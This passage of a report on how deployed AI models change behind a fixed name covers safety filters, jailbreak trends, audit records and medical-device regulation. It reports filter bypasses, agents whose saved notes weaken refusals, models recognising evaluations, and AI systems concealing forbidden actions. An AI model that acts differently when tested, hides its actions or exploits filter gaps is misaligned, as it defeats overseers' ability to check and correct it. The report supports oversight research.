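An alarm also doesn't identify the cause, because new weights, an edited system prompt and a different type of chip can all produce the same signal. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change, because any such change can spoil an experiment. They suggest using a cheap alarm to trigger a more thorough investigation.

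That investigation has to establish whether the change did any harm. A detectable change could be an improvement, and the size of a statistical difference is a poor guide to harm. On programming tasks, the distance Gao and colleagues measured between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

A provider can cheat by treating test queries differently. A lone "x" that arrives every hour is easy to recognise, so the provider could answer it with the genuine model and send everything else to a cheaper one. Testers can disguise their queries as ordinary work, but that makes the queries longer and more expensive. Chauvin and colleagues expect that getting caught would hurt a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. This is plausible for a large company but less so for shadow APIs. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals without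 clear identity information ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had already closed.

Rare faults are even harder to catch this way than with a large set of test tasks. In the early weeks of Anthropic's routing fault, a check of 15 requests would have had only about an 11% chance of including a misdirected one.

### Proof supplied by the provider

A provider that cooperates can offer stronger evidence than any comparison of replies. *TOPLOC* (2025) has the host save a compact record of the model's internal values as it generates a reply. A verifier with the same weights then runs the finished text through the model and checks that its values match the record. The check allows for the small differences between chips but not the larger ones caused by different weights, a different prompt or lower precision. In the developers' tests, it detected every such change without a false alarm.

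The code takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a reply of 1,000 tokens. Checking is fast because the verifier already has the whole reply and can process all the tokens at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model on computers belonging to many different people, used TOPLOC to check the computers' output up to 100 times faster than they produced it. The verifier can save more time by checking only a random sample of replies. If a host cheats on 10% of replies, a sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one of them.

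TOPLOC shows that a reply is consistent with a particular set of weights, prompt and precision. It doesn't show that the host sampled the tokens fairly, which INTELLECT-2 checked separately. The verifier also needs the weights, so a company that keeps its weights secret would have to share them with an auditor it trusts.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem. It is a piece of data that lets anyone confirm that a calculation was correct without seeing the secret numbers in it. A provider could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights and then prove that those weights produced a given reply. However, according to Chauvin and colleagues, a 2024 system called zkLLM needed several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, and each proof took up about 200 kilobytes. This is far too slow for every chatbot reply to include a proof.

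*IMMACULATE* (2026) aims to make proof-based audits efficient enough for practical use, and gives another reason to want them. A provider can overcharge by reporting more tokens than the model processed. This doesn't change the reply, so customers can't detect it by comparing outputs.

Secure hardware adds much less overhead. Some recent processors, including Nvidia's, have a protected mode in which the machine's owner cannot secretly alter the program or data. The chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software and weights it has loaded. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia H100 with and without this protection. With 64 requests at once, the protected server produced 2.9% fewer tokens per second, and the first token took 16% longer to arrive. With a single request, it produced 15% fewer tokens per second.

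An attestation is useful only if the customer can compare it with a trusted record. The provider would have to publish fingerprints of its weights and open its serving software to inspection, and customers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Even then, the attestation would show which program ran, not whether it worked properly. For example, when Claude's servers dropped the most probable token in 2025, they were running the code that Anthropic had deployed.

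## Whether safety test results still hold later

Suppose a chip's signed statement proves that a server runs the same weights that evaluators tested before release. It doesn't follow that the system is still as safe as their report said, because the weights are only one of the things that determine how much harm a system does. Extending the earlier notation for a single answer, the expected harm per request at time t is

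harm(t) = Σₓ Pₜ(x) Σᵧ p(y | x, cₜ; θ, sₜ) · Hₜ(y)

Pₜ(x) is how often people send request x, and Hₜ(y) is the damage that follows from output y. Before release, evaluators estimate this sum with their own test requests and with the instructions, tools and software of that day. Freezing the model fixes θ and nothing else, so the old result still applies only if five premises hold:

1. The served system is the same, including its prompts, filters and numerical precision.
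2. The model has the same tools, permissions and memory.
3. Attackers know no more than the testers did.
4. Ordinary users ask for the same kinds of help.
5. The tests represented real use in the first place.

### A different system under the same name

Claude Fable 5 had at least three sets of safeguards between June and August 2026, because Anthropic added a new cybersecurity filter in July and loosened the biology filters in August. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the August change cut blocked biology requests by about 85%, although the filters still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. A June test of the deployed system would therefore have understated its later protection against hacking and overstated how often it would block biology questions.

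New system prompts and quantization can also change what a model refuses. Testing the weights alone avoids some of these problems because fewer other components can change, but hardly anyone uses a hosted model that way.

### Attackers keep learning

A provider can keep its system the same and still see more attacks succeed. Suppose evaluators try 1,000 known attack prompts and ten of them work, a success rate of 1%. After release, someone finds a technique that works half the time. If a tenth of attackers adopt it, the overall success rate rises to 5.9%. Repeating the original test would still give 1%, because it doesn't include the new technique.

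In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023, and trained the detector on the first month of data. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The study tested only the detector, but a language model's own safety training also goes out of date. Piet and colleagues note that retraining a large model is so slow and expensive that its safety training is often months or more behind the latest attacks.

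Their data are old, and they partly simulated the spread of attacks by sampling from a public website according to users' votes. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. Attackers who adapted to the detector would probably have caused a faster decline.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a pair of filters, one for users' requests and one for the model's replies. In automated tests, they resisted a varied set of attacks, including strategies the developers had held back from training. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two classes of attack that could get past filters of this design because each filter saw only one side of the conversation.

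The researchers paid people to look for serious flaws, defined as attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants found 13 such flaws in 695,000 attempts. Four worked on all eight questions, giving at least half the detail of a model without safeguards, and took an average of 27 hours to find. The 2025 results were accurate for the attacks tested, but people with time and a reward found others.

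Even when an attack succeeds, the model may give a worse answer than it is capable of. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 using the GPQA Diamond science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. This difference suggests that attackers can look for techniques that reduce accuracy less.

A technique for getting round Fable 5's filters became known within days of the model's launch. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that it had prompted the US export controls imposed three days after the launch.

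### Better tools for the same weights

Evaluators test a model with the tools available at the time, and better tools may appear soon afterwards. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews five kinds of improvement made after a model's main training: tools, prompting methods, software that organises the model's work, ways of choosing among several answers, and methods of generating data. It compares them by their compute-equivalent gain. For example, if a web browser raises a model's score as much as training with five times the compute would have, the browser's gain is five.

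Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways to improve AI models after their original training. Most of the improvements helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some helped more than a twentyfold increase would. When an improvement required further training, that typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The study was a review, not an experiment, and some of the improvements change the model's weights. But Davidson and colleagues point out that a wide range of people could make such improvements, so the developer can't control them all.

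Measurements from 2026 show that a model's performance can improve greatly with its weights unchanged. In the news test described earlier, OpenAI's search service more than quadrupled GPT-5.2's score. The quality of the tool also matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did twice as well with one search system as with another, so an evaluator who had used only the worse one would have seriously underestimated the model.

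How much a tool helps an older model is also a poor guide to how much it will help a newer one. Saved notes, for example, improved Fable 5's card-playing far more than Opus 4.8's. These tests measured ordinary tasks, but better tools can help with dangerous tasks in the same way. A pre-release finding that a model can't do something harmful therefore depends on the tools and the amount of effort used in the test.

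Tools and permissions also change how much damage an output can do. In a chat window, a command that deletes a company's files does nothing until a person copies and runs it. If the model can run commands itself, the same output deletes the files. Rao and colleagues report that attendees at the NIST workshops said it was difficult to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and check each new feature before their organisations used it.

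### Memories that weaken refusals

Some agents save notes about completed tasks and consult them later. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such notes make an agent less safe, even when every note comes from a harmless task.

The researchers built agents on seven models and had them collect notes while using websites or doing chores in a simulated home. For each new task, the software retrieved the three most relevant notes and added them to the prompt. The researchers then gave the agents harmful instructions, and GPT-4o judged whether the agents had carried them out. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded without and with the notes.

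| Model | BrowserART (web) | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench (home) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
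| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

The rate rose in all 21 comparisons, which would hardly ever happen by chance. Several of the increases are small enough, though, that chance could explain each one on its own.

In a second experiment, agents added notes as they worked. Prompt length alone can change a model's behaviour, so the researchers also tested replacing the notes with extra system instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART was 37% at the start, 51% with notes and 38% with the extra instructions. For all five models compared, the rate with the extra instructions was within about three percentage points of the starting rate, so the content of the notes caused most of the increase.

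Zhao and colleagues then read the cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the notes were instructions for completing tasks, and none included a reason for the agent to stop. Some described an action that had been harmless in its original setting, such as lighting something in a kitchen, and others gave a general sequence of steps.

In a minority of cases, the agent's behavior changed instead because the notes showed it how to format its commands, which let it finish tasks it had previously failed by accident. It had seemed safe earlier partly because it was less competent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, these cases made up 38.9% of the changed cases in the simulated home.

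As agents accumulated notes during use, the success rate of harmful instructions rose early and stayed high, and safety kept declining in runs of more than 800 steps. Retrieving more notes at a time also made GPT-4o less safe. Notes about refused requests reduced the problem but also made the agents refuse harmless tasks.

A decline can also be sudden. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a case in which an agent's safety stayed stable until round 60 and then collapsed, so a check at round 50 would have found no decline. The paper also reports results for SE-Agent, a coding agent running on the large open model Qwen3-Coder-480B. After the agent built up a memory, its refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

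Deleting the memory should undo most of such a change, because the weights are still the ones that passed the tests. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of risk, supports this, since attacks succeeded much less often on the same questions without the accumulated memory. But the user also loses any useful notes the agent had made. Testing an agent with an empty memory shows how it behaves when first deployed, so evaluators also need to test it with the kind of memory it would have after months of use.

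### New uses and unrepresentative tests

A model's average failure rate can rise because people start using it for different tasks. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer to 0.1% of programming questions and 2% of long conversations about personal crises. If these conversations make up 1% of its use and programming questions the rest, the overall rate is about 0.12%. If their share grows to 10%, the overall rate rises to 0.29%, although the model is no worse at either task. A provider can correct for this by weighting its old test results by current use, but only if it tested both kinds of use.

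Even on the day of release, a model that passed every safety test could still fail many times. If a model passes all of 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of tests. At a million similar requests a day, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 3,000 failures a day. The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of real requests, but tests written by safety researchers rarely are.

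A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Rao and colleagues mention cases where models detected that they were being evaluated. Written reasoning doesn't always reveal this, so researchers at Anthropic developed a way to look for it in a model's internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), they train one copy of a model to describe a set of internal numbers in words, and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which encourages the first copy to include the important information in its description.

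The method was used on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some tests, the descriptions indicated that the model took the situation to be an evaluation, although it had not written this, and other methods supported this reading. Good behaviour in those tests is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary use, though the method doesn't show how the model would have behaved if it had taken the situation to be real.

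Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by basing them on real conversations. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, reports that replaying conversations from a live service measures misbehaviour more accurately. It also describes research in which training on data about how evaluations are designed made models score as safer on benchmarks. A frozen model has an advantage here because its training data can't include a test that researchers wrote after its training ended, although an agent with internet access could look the test up.

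### How defences improve around a fixed model

Defenders can also study a fixed model for years, and a fault they find in March will still be there to investigate in September. When they repair a filter, they can rerun old attacks and attribute any difference in the results to the repair, provided they have changed nothing else.

Piet and colleagues retrained their jailbreak detector every week on new requests, using its own verdicts as labels. With the detector set to flag one harmless request in 1,000 by mistake, weekly retraining reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%. Using the detector's own verdicts worked as well as having people label all the earlier requests every week.

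The method relies on attacks changing gradually. If the detector mistakes an entirely new kind of attack for a harmless request, it will be retrained on that wrong label. To address this, a second system checks whether a suspicious piece of text makes a model answer other questions it should refuse. This system missed more attacks overall but caught some new kinds that the retrained detector had missed.

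Cunningham and colleagues improved Anthropic's filters in three stages. They first replaced the separate filter for requests with one that checks the reply together with the request. The new filter was stronger but took 50% more compute to run, so they then had a small filter screen everything and pass about 10% of traffic to a larger one. The small filter can flag exchanges on weak evidence because it refuses nothing itself. Finally, they gave the initial screening to a probe, a very simple classifier that uses the numbers the main model has already computed while writing its reply. Exchanges the probe flags go to a combination of a probe and a separate filter.

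| Filter system | Serious flaws found per million attempts | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and replies | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter reading both | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then large | 8.8 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and filter | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is much better established than the gain in strength. The second row is based on two flaws in 226,000 attempts and the third on five in 569,000. If the two-stage system were no stronger than the first, it would still do at least this well by chance about one time in ten. The researchers also changed the forbidden questions and the rewards between rounds, and experts working outside the reward programme found attacks on the two-stage system that worked for all the questions. Nobody found such an attack on the final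 version in more than 1,700 hours of testing, if an attack counts only when it gets as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

Refusals of ordinary requests also fell, but the size of the drop depends on the comparison. The 2025 filters increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations. Going from 0.38% to 0.05% would mean 500 refusals per million requests instead of 3,800. In the table above, where the researchers tested their own version of the old design, the starting point was only 0.073%, or 730 per million. The 2025 filters also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, while the new ones add about 1%, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

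These filters cover a narrow range of weapons-related topics, where harmless requests are fairly easy to tell apart from dangerous ones. Cybersecurity is harder because programmers and attackers often ask for the same things. Fable 5's July filter stopped the reported technique almost every time but also raised more false alarms in everyday programming. The August change loosened its biology filters, and the 85% drop in blocks measures the benefit to users but not how many more dangerous requests get through.

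Providers can also search for new attacks faster than before. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system that attacks the company's biological-weapons filters. The goal was for the system to find at least as much as the hundreds of people in Anthropic's public reward programme combined. Anthropic compared it with the reward programmes it ran between 20 April and 11 September 2026, and declared the goal met in October, almost three months early. Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result. But such a system can run again whenever a filter changes, which would be impractical with hundreds of people.

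### Monitors that read internal activity

Besides filters for particular kinds of content, Anthropic runs monitors that check the model's internal activity for signs that it is doing something its users or developers don't want. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, the company's interpretability team says that tools for translating this activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors used in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

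Anthropic wants such monitors because a model's written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also says AI systems have attacked real computers and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and that investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time.

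The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, is similarly cautious. It warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that researchers don't have a good understanding of how well they work, and that some of the most useful may become less effective as AI develops.

Both warnings mainly concern new generations of models. A frozen model does not get better at silent reasoning, so a monitor that works on it should keep working for the same kinds of task. When the provider replaces the model, engineers must test the monitor again, and a probe trained on the old model's internal numbers will usually need retraining. Avoiding this repeated work is a reason to keep using a well-understood model for sensitive tasks even when a more capable one is available.

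### Recalling hosted models and downloaded copies

All these repairs work only if the provider controls the servers. Anthropic did, so it could withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone when the US export controls came into force in June 2026. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that access began returning the next day. Users of Fable 5 then got the new filter whether they wanted it or not. The withdrawal also cut off, for more than two weeks, customers who had done nothing wrong.

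Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't delete the copies on other people's machines or make their owners install a filter. Attackers can practise on a copy for as long as they like without anyone logging their attempts, and they can train it to stop refusing requests. A safety test of an open-weight model therefore needs to cover the model without its filters and allow for tools that don't exist yet.

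The developer's best opportunity to act is before release. Moonshot AI removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 23 October 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The weights became public on 4 November.

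The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement between the two versions. Much of a model's hacking ability is probably general programming skill, which Moonshot could not remove without making the model worse at its main job. Someone with a copy can also train it on the missing material or give it better tools. If either raises the score again, Moonshot can't add a filter to that copy.

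## Records and rules for auditing a model over its lifetime

Harm from an AI system may be discovered long after the output that caused it. A patient might sue a year after a model gave bad advice, by which time the provider may have changed its filters and system prompt several times. To find out what went wrong, an auditor has to rebuild the served system as it was when it gave the advice. A version name identifies the weights at best, so the auditor also needs a record of everything else that shaped the reply.

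### What the record should contain

| Item | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Weights | A hash of the model file and of any add-on weights |
| Numerical form | The precision and the quantization recipe |
| Serving software | Versions of the engine and compiler, and the type of chip |
| System prompt | The full text |
| Settings | Temperature, top-p and reasoning effort |
| Filters and routing | Filter versions and verdicts, and which model answered |
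| Retrieved text | The passages as they read at the time |
| Memory | The notes that the software added to the context |
| Tool results | Each command and what came back |
| Time | When each step happened |

The record also needs the user's input and the reply. A hash is a fingerprint that software computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size. Changing a single weight in a model file changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

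The provider can store each system prompt once and record its hash in the log for each request. Retrieved text takes more room because it differs between requests. At 20 kilobytes per request and a million requests a day, it would fill about 7.3 terabytes a year, which a large provider can easily afford.

### A hypothetical incident

Suppose an insurer's chatbot told a customer in November 2025 that a home policy covered flood damage. A year later the customer's house floods and the insurer rejects the claim. The insurer's log contains the question, the reply and the version name "assistant-2". An auditor loads that snapshot and asks the same question, and the chatbot correctly answers that the policy excludes floods.

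The version name leaves many explanations open:

- The search software found an outdated policy page.
- A note in the chatbot's memory wrongly said that the customer had bought flood cover.
- A tool returned another customer's policy.
- A filter sent the question to an older fallback model.
- The host was using a badly quantized copy that week.
- The model occasionally gives the wrong answer by chance.

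Different companies are responsible for these faults, and the repairs differ. Testing every combination of versions would also be slow. Suppose the provider used three system prompts, two releases of its serving software and two numerical formats that month, while the insurer had four versions of its policy page. That makes 48 possible systems. If one of them gives the wrong answer 2% of the time, the auditor needs 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. Running the same test on all 48 would take 7,152 attempts.

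With a full record, the auditor can see that the chatbot read a page the insurer had replaced in September. The auditor reruns the question 50 times with the old page and gets 46 wrong answers, then 50 times with the new page and gets none. The insurer had failed to refresh its search index, and retraining the model would not have fixed that.

The auditor may never reproduce the original reply word for word, because batching and random sampling can change the output. But the auditor can calculate the probability that the rebuilt system assigns to each token of the recorded reply. If the reply is far less probable than fresh replies from the same system, the record is probably wrong or incomplete.

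The behavior of systems with several agents is harder to reconstruct. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same instant. An auditor may then be unable to tell which agent acted first.

### Model signing

A hash shows whether two files are the same, but not who released them. Model signing also identifies who released them. The developer hashes every file in a release, lists the hashes in a document called a manifest, and signs the manifest with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, hash the files again and compare the results with the manifest.

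The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool can use Sigstore, a service that links a signature to a person's or company's online identity and records it in a public log. The log makes it hard for a developer to replace a file later and pass it off as the original.

A signature is no evidence that a model is safe, since a developer can sign a dangerous model too. It also covers only the exact files listed. A host that quantizes a signed model creates a file with a different hash, so the host should sign the new file and record the original model and the quantization recipe. Proving that a server ran the signed file requires further evidence, such as an attestation from the server's chips.

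### Keeping logs without keeping everything

Keeping conversations longer lets auditors investigate more, but it also leaves more for a thief, an employee or a court to read. Deleting names from the log doesn't fully protect users' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details of an AI agent's activities could help an outsider identify its user.

A dispute over ChatGPT shows how keeping records can conflict with protecting users' privacy. OpenAI normally removed deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* ordered the company to keep them as possible evidence. OpenAI objected that the order undermined its privacy promises to users. The obligation to keep new conversations ended that September.

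The European Union's AI Act generally requires companies that provide or use high-risk AI systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, once those duties take effect. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after they put the system on the market. An auditor looking into a year-old answer might therefore find the technical documentation but no logs from when the system gave that answer.

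Providers can reduce the conflict by separating the two kinds of record. Hashes, software versions and general system prompts seldom contain personal information, so a provider can keep them for many years. It can delete conversations sooner unless someone reports a problem. A customer who wants evidence for longer can keep the conversation while the provider keeps only its hash, which can later be used to check whether anyone has altered the text. The software should add a long random number before hashing. Otherwise, someone could work out a short message by hashing likely candidates until one matched.

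### Retired snapshots

Even a perfect log is of limited use if the provider has deleted the weights. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released or used significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model.

OpenAI publishes shutdown dates and suggested replacements for the models in its API. In November 2025, for instance, it gave developers about three months' warning before withdrawing the GPT-4o version used in ChatGPT. A shutdown notice gives customers time to switch models, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to keeping the weights or letting an auditor run them afterwards.

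Anthropic's promise to preserve weights is also not enough for an auditor, who needs a working service. The original serving software may not run on new chips, and newer software can produce different answers from the same weights. A provider that expects audits should therefore archive the serving software too, along with test prompts and their original outputs, so that engineers can check a rebuilt system against those outputs before anyone relies on it.

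### When the FDA reviews a change

Medical regulators have the most experience with these problems. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning by June 2026, and that these devices generally remain locked afterwards.

Whether a manufacturer needs permission to change a medical device depends partly on how the device was authorised. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that 159 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 went through a process called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The manufacturer must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness,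 or a major change to what the device is for. The strictest process, premarket approval, is mainly for high-risk devices. Changes to these devices generally require a supplement to the original application, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

A manufacturer can avoid repeated applications by having the FDA approve certain changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), published that August, recommends that such a plan have three parts:

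1. The **description of modifications** lists the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make and the performance each should achieve.
2. The **modification protocol** sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the results a change must achieve before release.
3. The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol limits the risks.

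The plan is optional, as FDA staff stressed in a webinar on the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). If a manufacturer has a plan that lists a change, and its engineers follow the protocol and meet its targets, the manufacturer documents the change and releases it. Otherwise, the ordinary rules apply, and they usually require a new application.

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises some of the agency's examples. A plan could allow a manufacturer to retrain patient-monitoring software to give fewer false alarms, but not to add a new kind of prediction. It could also allow a skin-lesion tool to be used on more smartphones with good enough cameras, but not allow a tool for doctors to become one for patients.

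*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under the authorised plan for Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The new version had to meet the manufacturer's sensitivity and specificity targets for the original. Engineers put each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. They also checked that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

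The December 2024 version of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan may be selling the device illegally. The guidance warns that the agency can respond with seizures or injunctions. It also recommends that labels mention the plan and describe updates that affect how people use the device.

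Another rule prevents updates from automatically becoming the standard for other products. A competitor seeking clearance by comparison with a device that has an update plan must use the version from before any changes under the plan. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

Plans can cover automatic updates and updates for a single hospital or patient. Two hospitals could therefore use different models under the same product name, so an auditor would need to know which version each site was running.

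### How many devices have plans, and what happens after release

Most AI devices have no such plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had plans, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Public documents for 72% of those plans covered all the elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way to notify users.

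Almarie and colleagues found predetermined change control plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found another 22 in radiology alone in 2025. The total of 50 is more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years. Differences in definitions or cut-off dates could explain part of the gap. The public records are also inconsistent. In the radiology review, the FDA's database did not match the summaries for 9 of 34 devices.

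The radiology review also found that the plans' public summaries described no continuous performance monitoring and specified no level of drift that would trigger retraining. Manufacturers may have such arrangements in confidential documents, but hospitals can't judge them from the summaries. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, a 2025 FDA draft said that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan".

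Finding out how devices perform after release is even harder. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 devices to registered prospective trials. Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. These figures suggest that very little of the evidence is public, though they don't show how many manufacturers track accuracy privately.

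Incident reports can't make up for missing records, because they cover few devices. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 691 devices and found 489 adverse event reports, which concerned just 36 of the devices. The reports covered 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Manufacturers recalled 40 devices 113 times, and software problems caused about three-quarters of the recalls. One fault could bring up the wrong patient when a doctor compared scans.

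A device with no adverse event reports may still be inaccurate. *AEGIS* points out that a gradual loss of performance doesn't count as a reportable event. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that the FDA's adverse event database also had a lot of missing, vague or misleading information about AI devices.

In November 2026, the patient-safety organisation ECRI said it would work with the FDA to track AI devices in hospitals. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reported that ECRI was still looking for hospitals to help develop the tracking framework. ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, urged buyers to decide how they would detect failures and who could take a device offline. The FDA is considering how to regulate devices based on generative AI. In a discussion paper announced in August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on monitoring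 these devices after release.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems in fields such as recruitment, credit scoring and medicine to monitor those systems throughout their lifetime. Providers must collect and analyse data on how well the systems perform and whether they still comply with the Act. They must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them.

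An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

Under the Act, a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the legal requirements. A change is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. The definition doesn't mention weights, so a new system prompt or the removal of a filter could qualify. Retraining may be exempt if the provider defined and documented it in the original assessment.

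The exemption resembles the FDA's plans, but manufacturers have less guidance on how to use it. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't say how precisely a provider must define future changes. The EU's medical device law also has no exact equivalent of the Act's "substantial modification", so a manufacturer may have to assess the same update in two ways.

Under European Commission guidance, a company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold is easy to apply but is a poor measure of risk, since quantization and small LoRA add-ons fall far below it and can still change a model's behaviour.

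### Updating a safety report when the model is the same

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, deals directly with frozen models. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a report on each of their most advanced models, explaining why they consider the model's most serious risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this justification no longer holds.

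The code gives several examples that don't involve new weights. Access to more tools, or to more computing power when answering, may have made the model more capable. People may be using it in new ways or building it into different products. There may have been a serious incident or near miss with this model or a similar one. Researchers may have found better ways to test models, or reasons to doubt the original tests.

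If the company is making the change itself, it must finish updating the report before releasing the changed version. Otherwise, it has a reasonable period after learning of the problem. Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, but they can skip this if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. A frozen model can therefore go longer than six months without a new report, provided nothing else has made the old one unreliable.

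The code's approach fits the evidence on frozen models better than a rule based on weights alone would. Its weakness is that the developer decides whether there are grounds for an update. A company that monitored its models poorly would find fewer reasons to reconsider its conclusions, although the code separately requires monitoring after release.

### Aviation's distinction between learned and learning systems

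In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes "learned" AI, which is frozen before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency makes a similar distinction, and its 2024 guidance on machine learning covered only systems that finish learning before approval.

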